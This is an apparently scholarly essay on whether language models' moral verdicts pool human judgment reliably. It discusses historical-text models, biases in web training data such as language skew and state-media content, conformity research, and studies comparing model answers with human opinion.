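Language models trained only on historical writing give some idea of what people in the past would have learned from pooled testimony. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The participants also predicted whether their model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither, and then saw its answers. The common belief that morality has declined weakened more among Talkie users than among GPT-5.5 users, which suggests that many Talkie users found its verdicts worse than they had expected. They often chose to ask it about women, immigrants, and racial and sexual minorities, whereas GPT-5.5 users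 asked more about the model's principles or its politics. The Talkie users evidently guessed where the old text would differ most from modern opinion, and those are mostly questions on which a dominant group once gained from the error.

The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) provide a more direct example. They learned from 3.1 billion words written before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness and was unfit for communal office, a stock figure of the time. A larger model wrote in the style of a demographic report and invented the numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines later. Given the neutral phrase "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first phrase invited the subject,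 so they show that the models had learned the prejudice but not how often it would appear. They also show that fluent, impartial-sounding prose is no sign that a model is free of the prejudice.

We can't treat the output of a model trained on historical text as a survey of what people believed at the time. Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, which over-represents literate and well-connected groups. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for testing how well models represent the past, gives a similar warning about asking a model what the Victorians thought. The Talkie release allows a cleaner comparison because it includes a second model with the same design and training budget, trained on the modern web. If researchers asked both models the same moral questions, the differences would show how much a model's verdicts depend on the period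 of its text. The researchers would still have to use their own judgment to decide which period was right about slavery or votes for women.

### Order and wording

Psychologists also test the reliability of moral judgments by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the judgments change. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews these experiments. Some vary the order in which participants judge cases, such as one in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, and another in which the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of it. Order has little effect on judgments of clear-cut cases. With harder cases, an earlier one can apparently make people stricter about a later one, but not more lenient.

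The evidence has weaknesses. Of the sixteen comparisons of order in the review, eleven had fewer than 100 participants, and the smallest had 17. Journals also seem to have favoured positive results, though the reviewer still believes the effect is real. The evidence on wording comes from a single paper with two samples, of 361 and 60 people. Half the participants read about who would die under each option in a trolley problem, and half read about who would be saved. The outcomes were the same, but the two groups' answers differed greatly.

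Other famous findings have held up less well. In one early study, hypnosis taught participants to feel disgust at a particular word, and some of them then condemned a student council representative for choosing discussion topics that appealed to both students and professors. An early experiment on cleanliness had 40 participants, some of whom unscrambled sentences about being clean before judging other people's conduct. A later, similar experiment had about 730. Several direct replications in this literature have failed, and the review concludes that the evidence does not support an effect of momentary disgust or cleanliness on moral judgment. It also finds no good evidence that men and women differ in the cases tested.

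Some of the clearest figures on how wording affects moral judgments come from studies of responsibility that Björnsson collects. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. In one study, 72% said that a particular man who killed his family there could be fully responsible for it, but only 14% said that people in such a universe could be responsible in general. A second study found a smaller gap, 79% against 52%. In another, 87% attributed responsibility when the story mentioned thoughts and plans as causes of people's actions, but only 41% did when it mentioned brain processes.

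### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Pooling removes the part of this unreliability that varies randomly from person to person, but not the part that everyone shares. The responsibility studies show that a shared wording can change the majority verdict. If everyone met the question in terms of thoughts and plans, 87% would say yes, but if everyone met it in terms of brains, 59% would say no. Under the margin formula, both verdicts would be close to certain, yet one would have to be wrong if the two wordings express the same question. Two cultures may likewise reach opposite verdicts, each close to certain under the formula, if one always calls reading a child's messages "checking" and the other calls it "spying".

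When errors run mostly in one direction, a majority can even be evidence against the answer it favours, as with the unfamiliar act that 58 of 100 people condemned. Björnsson's own version of that example is about whether people can be responsible if earlier events determine what they do. He supposes that we understand why many people would say no even if the right answer were yes, but that nothing comparable would lead people to say yes if the right answer were no. If 58 of 100 independent people say no, and the proportions are the same as for the unfamiliar act, the result is again about 270 times as probable if the right answer is yes as if it is no. Björnsson gives "no" a starting probability of 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1 against "yes", so the final odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of "yes", or 99%. The votes would be evidence for "no" only if at least 64 people said no.

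The same reasoning applies to practices that benefit the people who judge them. Suppose that 95% of people would approve of some profitable practice if it were innocent, and 65% would still approve if it were wrong. A poll in which 80 of 100 independent people approve is then about 5,000 times as probable if the practice is wrong as if it is innocent, because an innocent practice would rarely attract twenty objectors. In reality, we would have to estimate both percentages, which requires knowing how easily people excuse practices they profit from. And if the objectors had all heard the same sermon, their votes would be much weaker evidence.

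### Testing competence without assuming the answers

If we use our own moral opinions to judge whether people are competent, we assume that our opinions are correct, which is part of what we are trying to find out. Sinhababu proposes two ways to avoid this. In both, we treat a belief as the output of a psychological process, such as vision or wishful thinking, and ask how often that process produces true beliefs.

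The first is to check the process on matters where we know the answers. For example, people handle large numbers badly. Asked to mark a million on a line from a thousand to a billion, many put it in the middle, although it belongs almost at the thousand end. The same weakness seems to affect moral judgment. In one study, separate groups said how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If one process lies behind both results, its failure with plain numbers is a reason to distrust our sense of how much worse a big disaster is than a small one, and adding more people who think the same way would not correct the error.

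Sinhababu's second method is to look for contradictions. If a process leads some people to believe that genocide is permissible and others that it is not, some of its output must be false. If 60% of people say yes to a question and 40% say no, at most 60% of them are right. The method also applies when wording changes people's answers. In the study where 72% attributed responsibility to a particular killer and 14% attributed it to people in general, the average accuracy over the two wordings was 43% if the answer is yes and 57% if it is no. So people were right at most 57% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Björnsson cautions that different wordings may sometimes amount to different questions, in which case both groups could be right.

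Sinhababu also argues that if the process that produces our moral beliefs has gone wrong so often over slavery, punishment and the position of women, we should trust it less even where everyone agrees. Similarly, if one process produced all the doctrines of different religions, including the many that conflict, we could not safely rely on the few they share. But his own account of vision suggests a limit to this argument, since failing to see in the dark is no reason to distrust our eyes in daylight. If moral judgment fails mainly when the judge stands to gain, its failures over slavery are weak evidence about its reliability on petty theft. Psychologists would have to establish which conditions make it unreliable.

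These tests mostly set an upper limit on competence. The best available support for the claim that people do better than chance is Björnsson's presumption of competence, which stands until we find a specific reason to doubt it. We can at least look for such reasons one question at a time. For the question about the teenager's messages, a researcher could compare the answers of parents with those of adults who have no children, vary the wording between "checking" and "spying", and ask the same people whether their own parents should have read their letters. If approval depended heavily on who was doing the reading, we would have a reason to suspect a one-sided error before deciding which answer was right. If it didn't, the presumption of competence would be stronger, although parents and childless adults from the same culture could still share a mistake that none of these comparisons would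 reveal.

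## Whose moral claims the training text contains

Most people may judge a moral question correctly, but a language model learns only from those whose writing a developer has collected. On the web, some people publish thousands of times while most publish almost nothing, many keep unpopular opinions to themselves, and sites reprint one another's articles. This unequal representation does the most harm when the overrepresented people judge differently from everyone else.

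### Languages, countries and kinds of site

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of these pages with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
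|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has about thirteen times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Non-English text is also unevenly distributed across languages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss model, gives the language breakdown of FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web text. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents, Mandarin Chinese for 12.7% and German for 9.4%. Polish has more than twice as many documents as standard Arabic, though Arabic has several times as many speakers.

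Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. By Common Crawl's count, sites with European addresses make up 29.7% of the pages it collected in 2026, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0% and African ones 0.6%. Africa has about twice as many people as Europe, so Europe has roughly a hundred times as many of these pages per inhabitant. The gap in authorship is probably smaller, because another 45% of pages have .com or .net addresses, which people anywhere can use. Since 2017, Africa's share has doubled and Asia's has risen from 5.1% to 8.9%.

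A language can span several cultures. A Nigerian pastor and a Californian therapist may both write in English and disagree about what a teenager may keep secret from his parents. But English text leans towards a few countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions in large image collections mention the United States, Britain and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. Captions contain little moral opinion, but the people who write them probably resemble the people who write the surrounding pages.

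Much of the web contains no moral testimony. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's website and Fandom, which hosts encyclopaedias about films and games, among the sites that appear most often in Common Crawl. The archive omits pages that require a login, which excludes a great deal of social media. Developers then usually filter out pornography, duplicates and forums full of hate speech. This filtering probably removes some moral mistakes, but it reflects the developer's judgement rather than the majority view among writers.

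Publishers can also change the mix of training text by blocking crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles from FineWeb, a web collection used for pretraining, and its multilingual companion. The articles came from state or public media, ranging from the BBC to Russia's RT. In the English collection, the share of these articles from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump happened mainly because independent publishers began to block crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. These figures apply 2025 ratings of editorial control to every year, but the rise is also steep with 2022 ratings, from 33% to 82%.

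This matters little in English, where state and public media supply only about 0.2% of the pages. In Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China, they supply 17.8%, and more than half of that comes from outlets that governments control. A model that learned Uyghur from this collection would therefore get about a tenth of its text from those outlets.

### When a few writers produce most of the text

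We can calculate how much information a crowd loses when some members have more weight than others. Let each writer estimate how bad an act is, with independent errors of variance v, and let wᵢ be the weight of writer i, such as the number of pages she has published. The variance of the weighted average is v · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². Setting this equal to v/N, as with correlated opinions, gives the effective number of voices:

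N = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If everyone has the same weight, N is the number of writers. Now take a thousand writers, of whom 990 publish one piece each and ten publish 99 each, so that the ten produce half the text. The weights add up to 1,980, which squared is 3,920,400, and the squared weights add up to 10 × 99² + 990, or 99,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an N of 39.6, so the thousand writers count as about forty. N cannot exceed forty as long as the same ten people produce half the text, even if another million people write one piece each. If the writers' errors also had a correlation of 0.1, the thousand would count as only about eight.

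Posting on real platforms can be very unequal. Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. A thousand people who posted in those proportions would count as about 155 people who posted equally.

If each of the thousand writers is independently right 60% of the time, a majority with equal weights is almost always right. When ten of them write half of the published pieces, a majority of the pieces is right about 89% of the time. That is about as reliable as a majority of forty equally weighted writers, and still much better than one writer. The majority is less reliable if the ten agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the truth. If all ten take the wrong side, the other 990 can at best produce a tie, even if they are unanimous.

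The same arithmetic applies to cultures. The huge crowd from eleven cultures was right 92% of the time when each culture supplied an equal share. If one culture instead supplied 42% of the text, as English does in Common Crawl, and the other ten split the rest equally, the eleven cultures would count as fewer than five. The majority answer would then be right only about 74% of the time, barely better than a single culture's 70%. This calculation exaggerates the loss because English speakers don't form one culture, but it also treats cultures as independent, which they are not, and that dependence makes the majority less accurate.

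### Drowned-out majorities and mistaken ones

A pool of text can give the wrong answer because a loud minority drowns out a majority that is right, or because the majority is wrong. The text may give the same answer in both cases. In the 1959 Swiss referendum, about two thirds of male voters refused women the vote. If more than about two thirds of women wanted it, most adults were right, but the count left out the women among them. Otherwise, most adults were wrong, and counting everybody would not have helped.

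Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a recent example of a loud minority. In June 2020, when support for the slogan "Defund the police" was at its height, 31% of Americans backed it and 58% opposed it. By March 2021 support had fallen to 18%. Yet the slogan's supporters were prominent online, and someone who judged public opinion by social media could easily have taken them for a majority. Hill and Garner point out that the figures don't show whether the supporters were mistaken.

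Surveys can show when the training text misrepresents majority opinion. If 60% of the relevant text supports a view that 31% of people hold, a developer can reduce the weight of that text until the proportions match. But surveys cannot show that the majority is mistaken, because they would record the same mistake, and reweighting can even make the pool less accurate. In the United States of the 1840s, abolitionists were a small minority of free citizens but printed many newspapers, pamphlets and memoirs. Adjusting the printed record to match the opinions of free citizens would have greatly reduced the weight of the case against slavery, while including the opinions of enslaved people, who were mostly unable to publish, would have strengthened it. Counting opinions therefore cannot settle whose opinions a developer should include when reweighting text.

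### Sincerity and confidence

Some people make moral claims in public mainly to look good, which critics call virtue signalling. Levy argues in *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?* that most people who signal virtue are probably sincere. If so, their claims may still be useful as testimony. Levy cites an experiment by Jillian Jordan and David Rand in which participants reported less outrage at a wrong when they had better opportunities to display their virtue. A wish to look good was therefore part of the reason for their outrage. But the experiment was anonymous, so participants could not improve their reputations by reporting outrage, and he concludes that people really feel the emotions they report.

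Levy also compares insincere moral talk to mimicry. Hoverflies gain from looking like wasps only because real wasps exist, and a hypocrite likewise gains only if many people mean what they say. So sincere claims must be fairly common, but they need not be the majority on any given topic. Birds may avoid striped insects even if most are hoverflies, provided that the occasional sting hurts enough.

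In a separate paper, Levy argues that public moral claims are good evidence because of how many people make them and how confident those people are. Hill and Garner give two examples. A stranger who says "straight ahead two blocks and then first right" deserves more trust than one who thinks the station might be down the street. And if two friends who are as good at arithmetic as you agree on your share of a restaurant bill, and you get a different figure, you should probably accept theirs. Levy acknowledges that copying could undermine the argument, since someone who repeats whatever a guru says adds no evidence to the guru's word. But he argues that almost nobody copies so uncritically. Even young children will reject a parent's implausible claim in favour of a stranger's more plausible one.

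### Concealed opinions and conformity

Hill and Garner accept that testimony is evidence, but they doubt that people who talk about morality in public are independent enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply. They begin with people who hide what they think. Researchers can detect this by giving half of a sample a list of things that might make people angry, and the other half the same list with one sensitive item added, then asking only how many items make each person angry. The difference between the two averages shows what share of people object to the extra item, without anyone having to admit it.

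A 1998 study by Martin Gilens and colleagues used unobtrusive questions of this kind and found that 30.4% of Americans hid their opposition to affirmative action. The figure was 41.4% among liberals and 13.9% among conservatives. A later study by Alexander Janus found that 26% of liberals said they wanted to restrict immigration when asked directly, but 71% indicated this when asked indirectly. A collection of liberals' open statements would have shown a large majority against restriction, although most liberals privately favoured it.

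People also change their minds to fit the group. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines. They made errors about 1% of the time when alone, and 37% of the time after several others, who were secretly working with Asch, all gave the same wrong answer. Later research found that people conform about as often when the group will not learn their answer, which suggests that many come to believe the group. Hill and Garner also describe a 2012 study that asked participants the same moral question privately, then in a group, then privately again. In the group, 80% moved towards people who disagreed with them, and they did not move back when alone.

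Asch's participants were still right 63% of the time when everybody around them was wrong, so a large number of people under that pressure would usually produce a correct majority. In the opinion-leader model, a crowd whose members are right 99% of the time by themselves can still reach a correct majority when almost half of them copy a mistaken leader. If they are right only 60% of the time, the limit is a sixth. Conformity on the scale Asch observed could therefore leave a crowd reliable about the lengths of lines but unreliable on a hard moral question.

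Hill and Garner acknowledge that lying in a survey is not the same as lying in public, though they expect people to lie even more when their reputation is at stake. They may be right, but people can also hide an opinion in public by saying nothing, which removes a vote without adding a false one. The studies also don't show that the conformists were wrong. The affirmative action study shows that liberals hid their opposition, but not whether the policy was fair. Participants in the conformity experiments faced a group that agreed on the wrong answer, whereas people who read about parenting online usually come across some disagreement.

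They also hold Levy to too strict a standard when they say that Condorcet's theorem requires every voter to be independent. The original theorem does, but Hawthorne, Ladha and Pivato all proved versions that allow some dependence. The amount of dependence matters, and the studies do not measure it among the people who wrote any particular body of text. Hill and Garner think that the burden of proof lies with anyone who relies on the numbers. *What's wrong with virtue signaling?*, another reply to Levy, goes further and argues that virtue signalling undermines the evidence we normally get from what other people say. A model trained on public text learns what people were willing to publish, and without list experiments its estimates of what they hid are only guesses.

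### Copies, quotations and shocking cases

One person's claim can enter the training text many times. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear repeatedly. When Li and colleagues removed repeats across the whole collection, the number of state media articles they had found fell from 118 million to 58 million. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that captions in CC12M, a collection of about twelve million images, mentioned Iceland more often than any other country, and suggested that repeated content might be one reason.

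Exact copies are the easiest to remove. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, and found 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of that part, that shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked all those sites would still keep the other 88%, which would look like the views of many separate writers.

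A quotation also repeats a claim, often to reject it. Histories of slavery quote many arguments in its favour. A tally of sentences would count these as support for slavery, but a model that predicts words in context can learn that they appear after phrases such as "defenders claimed". Quotations are therefore less of a problem than copies, at least when the surrounding words make the writer's attitude clear.

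People also tend to write about contested or shocking acts, and seldom about what everyone takes for granted. A model may therefore see fewer explicit statements that parents shouldn't starve their children than complaints about some fashionable issue, so the number of claims about a question is a poor guide to its importance.

The bias affects stories as well as verdicts. Suppose that reading a teenager's messages uncovers a serious danger once in a hundred times, and that parents are fifty times as likely to write about those cases as about the others. There will then be 99 uneventful stories for every 50 about danger, so about a third of the stories will describe a danger that arises in 1% of cases. A model that treated these stories as typical would greatly overestimate the benefits of snooping. The many cases that Hagendorff counts in a model's favour would make it wiser only if it corrected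 for which ones people choose to tell.

### Whose views models repeat

Waight and colleagues offer the best evidence that the makeup of the training text changes a model's answers, although they studied attitudes to governments, not moral judgments. They further pretrained copies of Llama 2, an open model that had learned from little Chinese text, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the state had scripted, other news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web text. All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions more favourably than the original model did almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, the one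 trained on unscripted state news called the country a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment because both sets covered the same events in the same language. The difference was therefore probably due to how the state wrote about them. But a small model with little knowledge of Chinese is easy to influence, particularly by the text it sees last. The same 6,400 articles would have less effect if they were scattered among billions of others in a commercial model's training.

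Researchers cannot retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in different languages. In 75.3% of comparisons, nine people who did not know which language each answer came from judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China than the answer to the English one. The team also examined 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the country's main language. Where the press was free, they answered much as they did in English. This pattern could have other causes, since people in countries without a free press may write more kindly about their governments for reasons besides censorship. The experiment with Llama 2 makes it more likely that the training text is at least partly responsible.

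If moral opinions follow the same pattern, the woman who asks about her son's messages might get the judgment of Turkish writers when she asks in Turkish and of Swedish writers when she asks in Swedish. That could be a strength if the right answer depends on what families in each country expect. But differences in family norms don't make it harmless to present a ruler's opinions of himself as if they were neutral.

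The sources a chatbot consults while it answers can also change its verdict. Li and colleagues tested such chatbots with questions about territories that two countries claim. When the sources came from one country's state media, the answers shifted towards that country's position. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

Models from different companies may also share a moral outlook. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) put five questions to 39 models, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered them in 161 rounds, choosing each time from a restricted set of answers, which let Seror test whether its choices fitted a stable set of preferences. Seven models passed at the 5% significance level. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement),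 their preferred answers were mostly between 2.2 and 3.06. Six of the seven were similar enough that Seror's method often grouped them together.

Seror suggests that the models inherited this common core from the dominant opinions in their training data, but did not test this. The companies also train their models to be cautious on sensitive topics, which would produce answers near the middle whatever the text contained. Either way, asking five chatbots about the teenager's messages is less like asking five people than it may seem, because the models learned from largely the same text.

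### When models write the testimony

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. According to Wilson and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 learned from about ten trillion tokens (words and word fragments), about 40% of which other AI models had generated. Developers produce such text deliberately and choose what it contains, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the open web models have written. It does show that a developer is willing to replace much of the human-written text in its training data with model output.

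Models could end up training on moral opinions that they had produced, if people adopted those opinions and published them as their own. Evan Westra, another defender of virtue signalling, has described how a new moral norm can spread. A few sincere advocates propose it, people who want to look good repeat it, and the wider public takes the repetition as a sign that expectations have changed. Westra thinks this is a useful way to improve a society's norms. Hill and Garner point out that only the original advocates have judged for themselves, however many people end up agreeing. A chatbot could take the place of the people who repeat the norm, giving the same view to millions of users whose agreement would then seem to confirm it.

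A simple model shows how this could slow moral change. Let model-written text make up a share s of the pool and always repeat the majority verdict of some earlier time. Let p be the proportion of human writers who now support a different and better answer. The better answer gains a majority of the text only if

(1 − s) · p > ½

If models wrote 40% of the text and repeated the old answer, more than 83% of human writers would have to support the new answer for it to win a majority of the text. About two thirds of the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage in 1971 supported it, but that would not have been enough for a majority if a quarter of the text had repeated the 1959 vote against it. If one human writer in ten copied the models, the required support among the rest would rise to 93%.

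The result depends on models always repeating the majority view. If the earlier opinion had split 60 to 40 and model-written text kept the same proportions, the new answer would need the support of only about 57% of human writers. The danger therefore depends heavily on how faithfully models reproduce the spread of opinion, not just the most common answer. A developer could also reduce the danger by giving model-written text less weight, if they could recognise it.

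There is direct evidence for the first half of the loop. Waight and colleagues traced wording from the Chinese government to news articles, from there to other websites, and then into training text. When they gave commercial models ten words of a distinctive phrase from that material, the models supplied the other ten in 3% to 10% of cases. The second half is less certain. Waight and colleagues cite many studies that found language models persuasive, and in an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief that morality has declined. But people also change their minds after reading newspapers, and a short-lived change of mind may not reach the web.

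Some features of human judgment should also limit the effect. Westra argues that people examine other people's arguments more critically than their own, which would help them reject a chatbot's bad arguments. Hill and Garner reply that people are better at finding fault with rival groups than with their own, so users might do little to resist a chatbot whose views suit them. Copying a model that is right more often than its users improves the average opinion, though not on the questions where the model is wrong.

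Developers could test how far this has gone by training two models of the same design, one on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and one on later text. The earlier text contains very little chatbot writing. The Talkie researchers made the same kind of comparison between text from before 1931 and the modern web. If the model trained on newer text gave more uniform moral verdicts, feedback from models would be one possible cause, though a real change in opinion could have the same effect. Comparing the verdicts with surveys of people who seldom use chatbots would help distinguish these explanations.

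## Whether models outdo individual people in experiments

Good moral judgment in the training text helps users only if the model uses it well. A model could repeat a claim picked at random, follow the majority, or give a verdict that few of the writers would accept. In studies that compare models' moral answers with people's, the models often do better, but how much that means depends on how the researchers decided which answers were good.

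### From a spread of opinion to one verdict

Suppose a pretrained model is asked about reading a teenager's messages and, in line with the passages it learned from, gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" a probability of 0.4. How often it answers "wrong" depends on a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. The model answers "wrong" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, about 88% at 0.2, and almost always at temperatures close to zero. The same model can therefore act like a randomly chosen writer, a majority vote or something in between.

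Post-training can sharpen the verdict much further. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and training raises the odds of the answers they prefer. In theory, the final odds are the model's original odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the model and the raters both favor "wrong" by 60% to 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, a common value, the final odds are 1.5 × 1.5^10, or about 86 to 1, so the model says "wrong" 99% of the time. If 60% of the raters had instead preferred "fine", the model would say "fine" 97% of the time, despite its original lean toward "wrong". Real raters compare whole answers, not bare verdicts, and training usually stops short of this theoretical result, but a slight preference in a small group can still become a firm verdict. A developer who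 trains on written principles can override both the raters and the writers whose text the model learned from.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the pattern we would expect from this. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small, fairly old Meta model, often gave a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 to breaking a rule in a dilemma. Larger and newer models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, were nearly certain one way or the other. The paper suggests that the likely cause is training on raters' preferences, which penalises non-committal answers, but the models also differ in size and age.

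*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gives figures for the exaggerated preferences that van Duijn and colleagues describe in repeats of the Moral Machine experiment. It measured a preference as the probability of sparing one kind of character minus the probability of sparing the other. People's preference for law-abiding pedestrians was 0.4, which means they spared them about 70% of the time. For most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family it was 0.8, or about 90% of the time. But the same models had a weaker age preference than people, 0.2 against 0.5, so they did not exaggerate every human preference.

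Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result for ratings. A team led by Matthew Grizzard compared predictions from two older OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

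Models can also be unanimous where people are not. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), participants and ten models chose between pairs of composite profiles. On one set of comparisons, participants picked the profile the models favoured in 114 of 125 choices. On another set, participants were divided, but all ten models still favoured the same profile in each pair.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that larger and more capable models differed more from the public. Most of them gave more weight than the public to values that American liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise. The samples of questions and answers were small, but if the pattern holds, a more capable model is not simply a better estimate of public opinion. It might differ more because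 it judges better, or because its developers have different politics from the public.

Reasoning before answering could move a model even further from the opinions it learned, but it seems to change few verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios with their reasoning modes on and off. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts. Without reasoning, the models all agreed on 79 scenarios, and on the other 21 an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. Reasoning raised that average to 6.7, but the evidence that it increases agreement is weak, and some models hardly reasoned at all. Claude used an average of 33 tokens, compared with 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found instead that reasoning often made models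 more decisive and increased disagreement between them on trolley problems. Neither result shows whether reasoning made the verdicts better.

### The pluralistic moral gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between models' answers and the spread of human opinion. The researchers collected disputes from the same Reddit forum as van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Because models had probably learned from the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral terms, then kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as resembling the forum's content. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They put each dilemma to each model once for each human judgment it had received, and compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of the model's answers that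 did.

The average gap between the two shares was about 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 28 for Anthropic's. The gap was small when at least 90% of people agreed. It rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models when people were almost evenly divided, and these models often kept giving the same answer.

If a model always gives the majority verdict, the gap between its answers and people's widens as people become more divided. The gap is 5 points where people split 95 to 5, and 45 points where they split 55 to 45. The models were less rigid than this. If people split evenly, a gap of 34 points means that a model gives one answer about 84% of the time. But an even split has no majority to follow, so the models were taking a side for some other reason.

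Russo and colleagues measure models against the spread of human opinion, because they think moral dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer. If a dilemma does have one, a model that always gave it would be best, but would show a large gap from human opinion wherever people were divided. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often models are wrong, but it does show that users may hear a confident verdict on questions where a random writer's answer would be little better than a coin toss as a guide to what people think.

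The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their citations, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' citations and 5.5% of people's, while people cited child welfare more often than the models did. A woman asking a model about her son's messages might therefore hear a lot about his autonomy and less about other concerns many parents would raise.

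Prompting explains part of the gap. Russo and colleagues measured how often people cite each value on a given topic, drew sets of values at random in those proportions, and told the model to judge by each set. The gap fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for their best alternative, which combined the answers of several models. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 points to 11. The models could evidently produce a much wider range of views than they normally offered. The forum's users are mostly English-speaking and comfortable discussing their lives with strangers, so a model that matched them perfectly would still reflect one community's opinions.

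### When the majority writes the answer key

Most comparisons between models and people need a standard of correctness, and the usual one is the answers a group of people gave. This is a measurable proxy for moral correctness, and it can favour a system that follows the majority even when the majority is wrong.

Suppose 70% of a population hold one view on a question and 30% hold the other, and researchers treat the majority answer of five randomly chosen people as correct. By the binomial formula, this panel sides with the larger group 84% of the time, so a system that always gives the population's majority view scores 84%. Another randomly chosen person agrees with the panel if both side with the larger group or both with the smaller one, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163, or about 63%. The system beats the typical person by about 20 points, whichever view is true.

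| | Score against the panel | How often right if the majority is right | How often right if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that always gives the majority view | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Person chosen at random | 63% | 70% | 30% |

A larger panel makes the problem worse. With 101 people on the panel, the system scores almost 100% and the individual 70%, because the panel reproduces the population's view almost perfectly, including its mistakes. In a society where 70% of people approved of slavery, a system that also approved of it would score just as well. Delphi's 92.8% agreement with human labels was the same kind of score.

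In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked models to predict the average ratings, and measured how far each model and each person was from the average. GPT-4.5 was closer than all 555 people. When the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers, like the participants' own, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still more accurate than 98.7% of people, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

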